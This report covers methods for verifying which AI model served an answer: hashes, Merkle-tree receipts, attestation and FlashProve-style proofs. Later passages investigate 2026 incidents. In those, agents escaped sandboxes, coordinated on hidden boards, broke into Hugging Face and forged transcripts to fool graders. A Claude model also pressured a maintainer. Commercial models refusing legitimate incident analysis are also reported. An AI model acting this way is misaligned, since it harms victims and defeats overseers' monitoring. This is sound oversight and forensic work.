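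*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It compared eight model configurations with the official versions, using questions on mathematics, science and safety. The models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave different answers from the official versions on both mathematics and science. A separate method, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers, also suggested that these models differed from the official ones.

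The evaluator still has to interpret any difference the test finds. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about two of every 40 comparisons between identical models, and a real difference may come from a new filter or a hidden instruction that the developer has disclosed. Passing the test is even weaker evidence, because *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that the test covers only the sampled answers and does not certify that a provider serves the right model. A provider that recognised the evaluator's account could give it the real model and everyone else the cheaper one, so evaluators should buy access under an ordinary customer's name and mix the test prompts with normal work.

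An evaluator inside the company can check individual answers by running them again. Song accepts that this works when the checker has the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used to choose each token. The match will not be perfect, because a chip's rounding depends on details such as how many requests it is handling at once. But substituting a cheaper model should produce many more mismatches than rounding alone.

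### Committing to weights and logs

A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can commit to a set of weights by publishing their hash, without revealing the weights. If it later shows an evaluator different weights, their hash will not match the published one.

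The published hash of the weights does not show that any server uses them. An evaluator on the premises could hash the weights before testing them, then hash the weights on several randomly chosen customer servers without warning. The developer could still swap the model between visits, but it would risk being caught at each one.

For logs, the developer can use a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. After publishing the root for a given day, the developer cannot change, add or delete an entry for that day without changing the root. To prove that a log of ten million entries contains a particular one, the developer needs to show only 24 other hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

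A hash tree gives no protection if the developer removes an entry before publishing the root. Signed receipts can expose the removal. With each answer, the developer sends the customer a receipt containing the time and a hash of the exchange. The customer can later ask for proof that the tree contains the matching entry. If the developer cannot provide it, the signed receipt is evidence that the exchange took place. Web browsers already use a similar system to catch fraudulent website certificates.

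In a constructed example, a developer deletes 1% of its log entries at random before publishing the root, and customers hold 300 randomly chosen receipts. Each receipt has a 99% chance that its entry survived, so the chance that at least one receipt has no matching entry is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951, or about 95%.

| Share of entries deleted at random | Chance of detection with 300 receipts | With 3,000 receipts |
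|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

Now suppose the developer deletes 1% of a log of ten million entries, and all 100,000 deleted entries concern one customer who holds no receipts. Every receipt still has a matching entry, so the chance of detection is zero, even if the other customers hold receipts for all 9.9 million remaining entries.

The second case is more realistic, because a developer with something to hide would delete the records of a particular incident. Receipts therefore work best if every customer gets them automatically, someone other than the developer stores copies, and an auditor chooses which ones to check only after the root is public. Invoices give a rough extra check. If a customer paid for 50 million tokens in March and the log accounts for 48 million, the missing 2 million need an explanation.

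Internal deployment is harder to cover, because the developer's own agents have no outside customers to hold receipts. The developer's systems would have to send a hash of each action to an outside server as the action occurred. An evaluator would also need to confirm that every agent was connected to that server.

With this method, the developer can delete the text of a conversation and keep the hash, which shows that the entry once existed. The developer should add a random number to each entry before hashing it and delete that number along with the text, so that nobody can recover a short message from its hash by guessing.

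A receipt shows what the developer acknowledged, but not which model produced the answer. Song rejects signed receipts as proof of the model's identity because the signer is the party under suspicion. Also, if someone falsifies a record before the developer hashes it, the commitment preserves the false version.

### Hardware that attests which program ran

Secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment or enclave, lets outsiders check which program is running on a machine they do not control:

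1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes the information needed to recognise its signatures.
2. When someone loads a program, the chip hashes it and encrypts the program's memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the hash. This statement is called an attestation.
4. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program they have already inspected.
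5. If both are right, the evaluator sends the test questions, encrypted so that only that program can read them.

The evaluator can confirm the model as well as the program only if the program hashes the weights as it loads them and stops when they do not match the developer's commitment. The servers that run the model for customers must then attest to the same hash. Otherwise the evaluator cannot tell whether the model they tested is the one the developer sells.

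Companies already use this hardware to protect data. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) presents Google Cloud's products of this kind. Google's Private AI Compute, which handles users' personal data, gives a server its credentials only after checking the server's attestation against "internal reference values", according to the technical brief quoted in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Google makes that comparison itself, so the check alone does not show an outsider which model answered a question. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on servers that would have to prove they are trustworthy before reading users' data, which would also help protect model weights.

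*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to safety benchmarks, running them inside secure hardware so that neither the test data nor the model is exposed. In August 2026 Google tried something similar with one of its own models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests that hid the weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own questions. OpenMined, the nonprofit that supplied the software, says the model's answers were also hidden from Google.

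An earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used only public material, including GPT-2, from 2019. The Google pilot was a clear advance because both sides had real secrets to protect. But Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model, and the pilot's aim was to keep secrets rather than to show that customers received the same weights.

Secure hardware runs the model in the ordinary way, so it needs far less computation than a mathematical proof of each answer, but the evaluator has to trust the chip maker. The risks Song lists are the maker's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. *Attestable Audits* accepts this dependence on the maker and cites BadRAM, an attack that interferes with how a computer addresses its memory. Physical attacks are a particular worry here because the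 party under suspicion may own the machine.

Google's pilot ran in its own cloud, and its Private AI Compute runs models on chips that Google designs. If one company makes the model, the chip and the data centre, an attestation from that chip is weaker evidence than one from a separate manufacturer's chip. An independent laboratory could reduce the problem by inspecting the chip's design and security keys.

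### Proving that a given model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the statement is that the committed weights, given a certain prompt, produced a certain answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. In outline, the method works like this:

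1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, once for each model.
2. After answering a request, its software repeats the calculation in whole numbers and records the intermediate results.
3. The software encodes the record as polynomials, formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1, and commits to them. It arranges them so that certain equations hold everywhere only if each step of the calculation was correct.
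4. A hash of these commitments determines the random points at which to check the equations. The provider cannot choose convenient points, because any change to the record changes the hash.
5. The user's computer checks the values at those points. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials stop the values from revealing the weights.

A few points are enough because two different polynomials agree in very few places. If their highest power is one million, they can match at no more than one million points. With 2^64 points to choose from, a false record would pass a single random check with a probability of at most

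1,000,000 ÷ 2^64 ≈ 0.00000000000005,

or about one in 18 trillion. Real systems use several checks and more elaborate equations, but they rely on the same fact.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters (learned numbers) and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that only one other system had proved this model's output, taking 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. When FlashProve handles 24 requests together on one H100 AI chip, it proves about 110 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. A 1,024-token request handled alone takes about a minute, based on the speeds in Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

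Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes 39 minutes and lasts for about 16 million requests. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a rival system proves a model with 32 billion parameters, and its comparison includes an older system called zkLLM. Song's own prototype has proved only much smaller models in full.

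| System | Largest model | Time | Main limitation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per answer | Approximates parts of the model | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | About 110 tokens a second | At most 1,024 tokens per request | Pogorelec, Razzaq |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Could leak private weights | Solberg |
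| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion for its main timed proof | 450 seconds | Tolerates some incorrect computation | Song |

Proving every answer would take too much computing for most services, but an auditor could ask for proofs of one in a thousand answers, chosen at random. At FlashProve's rates, that would add about 7% to 9% to the provider's chip time. By the same calculation as for receipts, if the provider swapped models for 1% of its answers, 300 thorough proofs would have a 95% chance of including at least one swapped answer. The auditor would have to choose the answers after the provider had sent them, and the provider would have to keep whatever it needed to prove them.

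### What the current proofs miss

Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. If the model were completely swapped for a cheaper one that picks the same token 90% of the time, a single proof would miss the swap 90% of the time, but 30 proofs on different answers would have about a 96% chance of catching it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly.

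FlashProve also does not check the random choice of tokens. Nor does it detect when a reply has been cut short, so an attacker could remove a warning from the end of an answer without invalidating the proof. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it should stop, and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But its proofs reveal some information about the model, and about 20,000 of them are enough to expose private weights. Solberg therefore recommends the present version of Sable for auditing models with public weights. He built a competitor to FlashProve, but the omissions he describes are part of FlashProve's design, and anyone can check them in its public code.

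A deeper problem is that both systems' proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, while companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, which chips round during the calculation. FlashProve's version rated a different next token most likely than the 16-bit original did at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's differed at 13.7%. Two of Sable's models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two common benchmarks, so they were not much less capable. But an evaluator who tested the original would have no guarantee that the version covered by the proof behaves the same way. A provider could solve this by serving the whole-number version to everyone, including evaluators.

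Song objects that a provider running the ordinary model would sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. These failures could gradually reveal something about the model's hidden calculations. His design keeps the ordinary software, records its calculations, and proves a random selection of them, allowing for rounding. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also check random parts of a recorded calculation. They tested their method on Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters.

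By default, Song's system accepts an answer if just under half of the calculation, or just under half of the tokens, breaks the rules. He chose this threshold to catch money-saving tricks, which usually affect most of an answer. Reducing it to 10% would raise the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. This tolerance matters more for safety, because deleting one word changes "do not" to "do". Song explicitly states that his system isn't meant to protect against small changes to an answer.

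Mistakes in the software could undermine any of these guarantees. Anthropic used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove FlashProve's main security properties. But Pogorelec reports that the company does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Claude helped build FlashProve, so people outside Anthropic have good reason to audit the code that accepts or rejects proofs.

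### Authenticity and safety

Commitments, server attestations and proofs of each answer can establish that the material is genuine, but evaluators still have to find out whether the model is safe. A model that readily explains how to make a nerve agent could pass all these checks. Similarly, a double-blind test with questions that are too easy produces a genuine score that is weak evidence of safety. The weights are also only part of what customers use. Turning off a filter in front of the model wouldn't change the model's hash, so a commitment should also cover the filters, hidden instructions and tools.

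These methods also cover only the systems connected to them. If a developer attests 1,000 servers, an evaluator learns nothing about a separate cluster where staff run an unreleased model. To look for such a cluster, the evaluator has to compare chip purchases, electricity use and staff accounts with the official list of machines.

| Stage | What has reached it by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deployed | Secure hardware that protects users' data. Statistical comparisons are also ready to use, and researchers have run them on commercial interfaces |
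| Demonstrated | Double-blind tests of a small Gemini model. Proofs of answers from models with public weights |
| Proposed | Receipts for AI logs. Routine proofs or public attestations that customers of a closed frontier model receive the version evaluators tested |

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes using secure hardware to give outside evaluators information about a model's internal calculations without revealing its weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed with OpenMined to research confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Anthropic hopes regulators could eventually use proofs to confirm that a company's chips serve only approved models. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical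 tools are not yet ready for an international agreement to restrict AI. This assessment fits the limits of the prototypes.

Even without better proofs, evaluators who work inside a developer can hash the weights they test, compare the result with hashes of the weights on randomly chosen servers, and rerun a random sample of logged answers. A colleague outside the developer can send the same prompts from an ordinary customer account, keep the replies, and check that each exchange appears in the developer's log. The developer should not know which account the colleague is using.

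## Investigating an incident when several parties hold the record

When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the developer has a record of what the agent did and how it reasoned, while the victim has a record of what happened to its systems. Either record can be incomplete or false, so an investigator needs to compare them. The best-documented case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

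OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security holes and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and to reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, agents entered Hugging Face's systems using login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, exploited further weaknesses there, and copied private data and code.

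### What each party held

| Party | What it held | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The models, the agents' transcripts and messages, its own security alerts, and training records | A full view of the damage at Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | A log of the attacker's actions, and knowledge of what the attacker had reached | The attacker's identity and reasoning |
| METR and Redwood Research | Six days at OpenAI with transcripts, messages and staff | The main model, and direct access to OpenAI's systems |
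| CrowdStrike, a security company | Whatever OpenAI and its lawyers showed it | Independence from OpenAI |
| JFrog, a software company | Knowledge of the program that the agents exploited to get out | Any view of why they did it |

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. It describes CrowdStrike as one of several experts "retained to assist counsel", who also helped validate key findings. OpenAI does not say which findings, so readers can't be more confident in any particular one because of CrowdStrike's involvement. A firm hired through a company's lawyers works for that company, and the arrangement can help keep the firm's conclusions confidential.

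JFrog's role was smaller but easier to check. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release notes list eight security flaws credited to OpenAI. JFrog could therefore confirm that the program had flaws, but not that the agents had used them.

### How the two companies connected their cases

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the break-in.

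On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail. The matching records are strong evidence because the two companies collected them separately, for different reasons.

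### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR staff and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and findings.

| Term | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
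| Dates in scope | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all transcripts from 7 July onwards |
| Questions | Seven, on the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
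| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free computing credits |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did so.

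The investigators' most useful step was testing whether they had been given enough records. After the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They then picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack. They could trace only 3 of those 15 to an author in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

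OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to an agent in the enlarged collection. If the collection had covered less than about 95% of messages, the probability of tracing at least 99 would have been below 5%. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimated that the collection covered a little over 90% of the board's activity. The check could not reveal agents that had never used that board.

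Anyone investigating an incident can copy this method if they have two sets of records that should correspond, such as messages and transcripts, and can draw a random sample from one of them. The method also changed the findings, because the investigators did not discover until the third visit, when they had the fuller collection, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

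### False entries, and AI that reads them

The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to see whether they had cheated. Some developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests of the technique, but more skilful forgeries would be harder to find. The agents did not appear to tamper with their chains of thought, so these are a useful check on the recorded actions.

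The three investigators could not have read the material themselves, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and overlooked several of the false entries. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the investigators warned that relying on the agents could weaken their findings.

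The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol as a reviewer even though it had taken part in the attack, which gave more reason to doubt its reviews. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer said that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that the AI reviewers were lying, but doubted that they would have noticed if they were.

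Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. METR's team ran into similar filters until OpenAI turned them off. A victim cannot count on a developer to do that, so organisations should have a capable model ready on their own machines.

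Investigators could reduce these problems by having models from two developers read the same transcripts, then personally reviewing any disagreements. They could also test the AI reviewers with planted misconduct, as evaluators test a developer's monitor.

### Which facts have a second source

Two parties' accounts are not independent evidence if they rely on the same record. When OpenAI and METR describe the same transcript, a false entry in it could mislead both. Hugging Face's log is separate evidence because Hugging Face recorded it on its own systems.

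| Fact | Who could supply it | Confirmed by a separate record? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, through matching credentials, server name and outside account |
| Activity peaked on 11 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes |
| The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes |
| The research model did most of it | OpenAI | No, though METR and Redwood checked OpenAI's transcripts |
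| What the agents were trying to achieve | OpenAI | No, and OpenAI and the investigators describe it differently |
| Agents were already using improvised message boards in May | OpenAI | No, though several of its researchers told the investigators the same |
| Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July | OpenAI | No |
| The public models and datasets on Hugging Face showed no sign of tampering | Hugging Face | No |

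The agreement about 11 July is especially good evidence. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacker, 7,677 of which took place that day. METR and Redwood counted messages on a board inside OpenAI and found that they peaked on the same day.

Some of the facts that only OpenAI could supply count against it. On 27 June, three weeks before OpenAI realised what had happened, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the agents and their message board, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the shared service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, the day before agents set up a new board. A company has little reason to invent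 such details, so they are fairly credible even without a second source.

Other claims by OpenAI favour the company and need checking. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outsider could test this by running the old transcripts through the new monitor, along with ordinary transcripts to see how many false alarms it raises. OpenAI also says that its agents' tendency to attack outside systems "can drop" more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its products. Readers also need the typical figure, because "can drop" describes a best case.

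### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they had worked out how to generate the expected answers. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer could stop agents from stealing answers by keeping them off the internet, but agents trying to fool a grader would still have a reason to break in wherever they thought they might learn about it.

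The two reports also seem to conflict about the false entries. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but the investigators found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's monitors may use a different log, but neither report establishes this. The gap is important because a monitor that reads falsified transcripts could miss the next attack.

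OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on the same day. OpenAI had commented on several drafts of the investigators' report and drew on their work for its own, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand. If the two sides had exchanged final versions a few days before publication, they could have added a list of their remaining disagreements, with the evidence each side relied on.

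### Whether the terms were too tight

Critics said that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. The period under investigation excluded the message boards of May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The seven questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The scope also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how well it responded. Some denied that the investigation was independent at all, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the same people again.

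In OpenAI's favour, it invited the investigators back twice, though it had planned for only two days. It gave them far more data when they showed that the first set was incomplete, and raised their limit on using its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Wijk and colleagues called its staff forthcoming and wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

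The extensions largely resolved the complaint about missing records, but OpenAI never widened the date range or the set of questions. The investigators could therefore give a good account of what the agents did that week, but could not say whether OpenAI should have stopped them in June. OpenAI is reviewing that question itself, although it is the one whose answer could hurt the company most.

The investigators also admitted that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

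### A testing accident and a late warning

The tester can also be a party to the incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks, with internet access enabled and safeguards disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The institute had the record of the test, and Anthropic had the model. Both published analyses in October, the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

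The institute replayed the scenario, which METR's team could not do at OpenAI. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This weakens the explanation that it attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, unless it did not believe what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

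The institute had set up the test and Anthropic had trained the model, so both had something to explain. If only one had published, readers would have had reason to suspect it of blaming the other. Anthropic described its own model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not know there was anything to investigate until it heard about the breach in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

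Evidence can be lost during a delay of that length. If an organisation deletes its access logs after 60 days, a warning that arrives after 90 days leaves only the developer's account of what the agent took. Hugging Face had caught its intruder within days and could compare its log with OpenAI's. Legal reporting deadlines can shorten the delay, but a developer should warn a possible victim as soon as it has a serious suspicion.

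### How to investigate the next incident

The developer and the victim should each start by copying their records, before they repair anything, and giving a hash of the copies to an outsider. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. They also saw no messages from the board that agents had used before the rebuild of 6 July, and had to accept OpenAI's word that nothing critical was missing. OpenAI says it kept the old system's storage, so someone may still be able to check this.

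Someone other than the developer should then set the scope. The victim is well placed to propose questions because it knows what it still does not understand. Investigators should also be free to follow related events outside the agreed dates. At OpenAI, this would have led them back to the May message boards and forward to the 19 July break-in.

Next, the investigators should try to reproduce the behaviour. OpenAI had encrypted the main model and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible emergency measure, but investigators could safely run such a model on sealed machines with imitation targets. They could then change one condition at a time, for instance by replacing impossible tasks with solvable ones.

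OpenAI's figures suggest that this experiment would be worth doing. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Impossible tasks probably pushed agents towards the board, but only an experiment could show whether the attack would have happened without them. The investigators would need to run many agents together, because the agents achieved things as a group that a single agent probably could not have.

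Interviews should include the people who made decisions during the incident. METR's team asked to speak to researchers investigating it, which suited questions about the agents' behaviour. To find out why nobody stopped the test in June, an investigator would have to question the staff who were on call, preferably before the company settles on its official account.

The investigators should also compare the developer's transcripts with the victim's logs, entry by entry. METR and Redwood used Hugging Face's published timeline, but both of their main datasets came from OpenAI. If investigators pick 300 actions at random from the victim's logs and find all of them in the transcripts, they can be about 95% confident that the transcripts cover at least 99% of the logged actions. The comparison can also expose a forged transcript, because the victim's computer records the command it received even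 if the agent falsified its own transcript.

### Access and cost

Before its team arrived at OpenAI, METR had described what a full investigation needs, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts. The July investigation met only some of these needs.

| What METR asks for | What its team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and recreate similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
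| Complete transcripts or test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| AI searches of training data for similar behaviour | None |
| For deeper work, retraining a model without certain data to see what changes | None |

The last two matter because they bear on why the behaviour arose. OpenAI searched its own training records and found that cheating had become more common during training, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for it. No outsider has checked these findings. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, OpenAI may fix the wrong part of its training, and the behaviour may return.

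METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. It estimates that a two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million, a large part of it for computing. At the rate of spending during the six days at OpenAI, two months of AI analysis would cost about $4 million, excluding model retraining and salaries.

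Nobody will spend that much on every incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* alone documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and investigating each at that price would cost at least $440 million. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Harm to an outside organisation and tampering with records are good grounds for a full investigation, and the Hugging Face incident involved both. If the developer supplies the computing credits, it should commit them in advance so that it cannot cut them off when the findings are unfavourable.

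## Using powers that only governments have

OpenAI decided what METR's investigators could examine after the July break-in, and no law entitled the investigators to more. A government can act without the developer's consent. It can order a company to produce documents, fine it for refusing, protect employees who report a danger, and take a model off the market. Its intelligence services also know things about attackers that no private evaluator does.

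Many governments lack the means to use these powers well. Few officials can judge how a company trained a frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the US government lacks the capacity to address extreme threats from frontier AI, and proposes a larger testing centre with high-security computers and specialist staff. Governments can also be slow, and their testers may answer to politicians who want the developers' investment.

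The United States has strong emergency powers but weak routine ones. In June 2026 it cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, but no federal AI law gives it a regular right to inspect any AI model.

### How two governments test models

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory powers and tests models under voluntary agreements. Developers have often given it access to models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off. The institute publishes some results itself, and others appear in the developers' system cards. Although it is independent of the companies, its parent department also signs partnership agreements with them, so it is not independent of the government's hopes for those companies.

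The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also depends on agreements with companies. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial systems. An agency's duty to promote a technology can conflict with its duty to check it, which is partly why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

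By November the US centre was tiny, had no permanent leader, and was no longer publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. The White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Neither report shows that anyone changed a test result, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone did if the centre publishes nothing.

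The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells other agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

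Thirty days is generous by current standards, given that Apollo Research had three for GPT-6 Astra. But developers don't have to take part, and the order explicitly authorises no mandatory licence or approval before release. It also covers only cyber abilities, so the benchmark would not detect whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless identifies "significant institutional architecture" in the order. A later government could make the same tests compulsory without having to design them.

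The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for this testing, but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, but is much harder to justify for the rules on who tests what and what happens when a model does badly.

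The NSA also has a conflict of interest. In the spring it was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The agency that decides which models are dangerous may therefore want to use some of them itself, and it is part of the Pentagon, which is in dispute with Anthropic.

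### A state checks OpenAI's own rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level of danger in its own framework. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published test results that bear on this rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one imitated a well-defended company, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in.

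Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which almost any criminal could afford. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's small and weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

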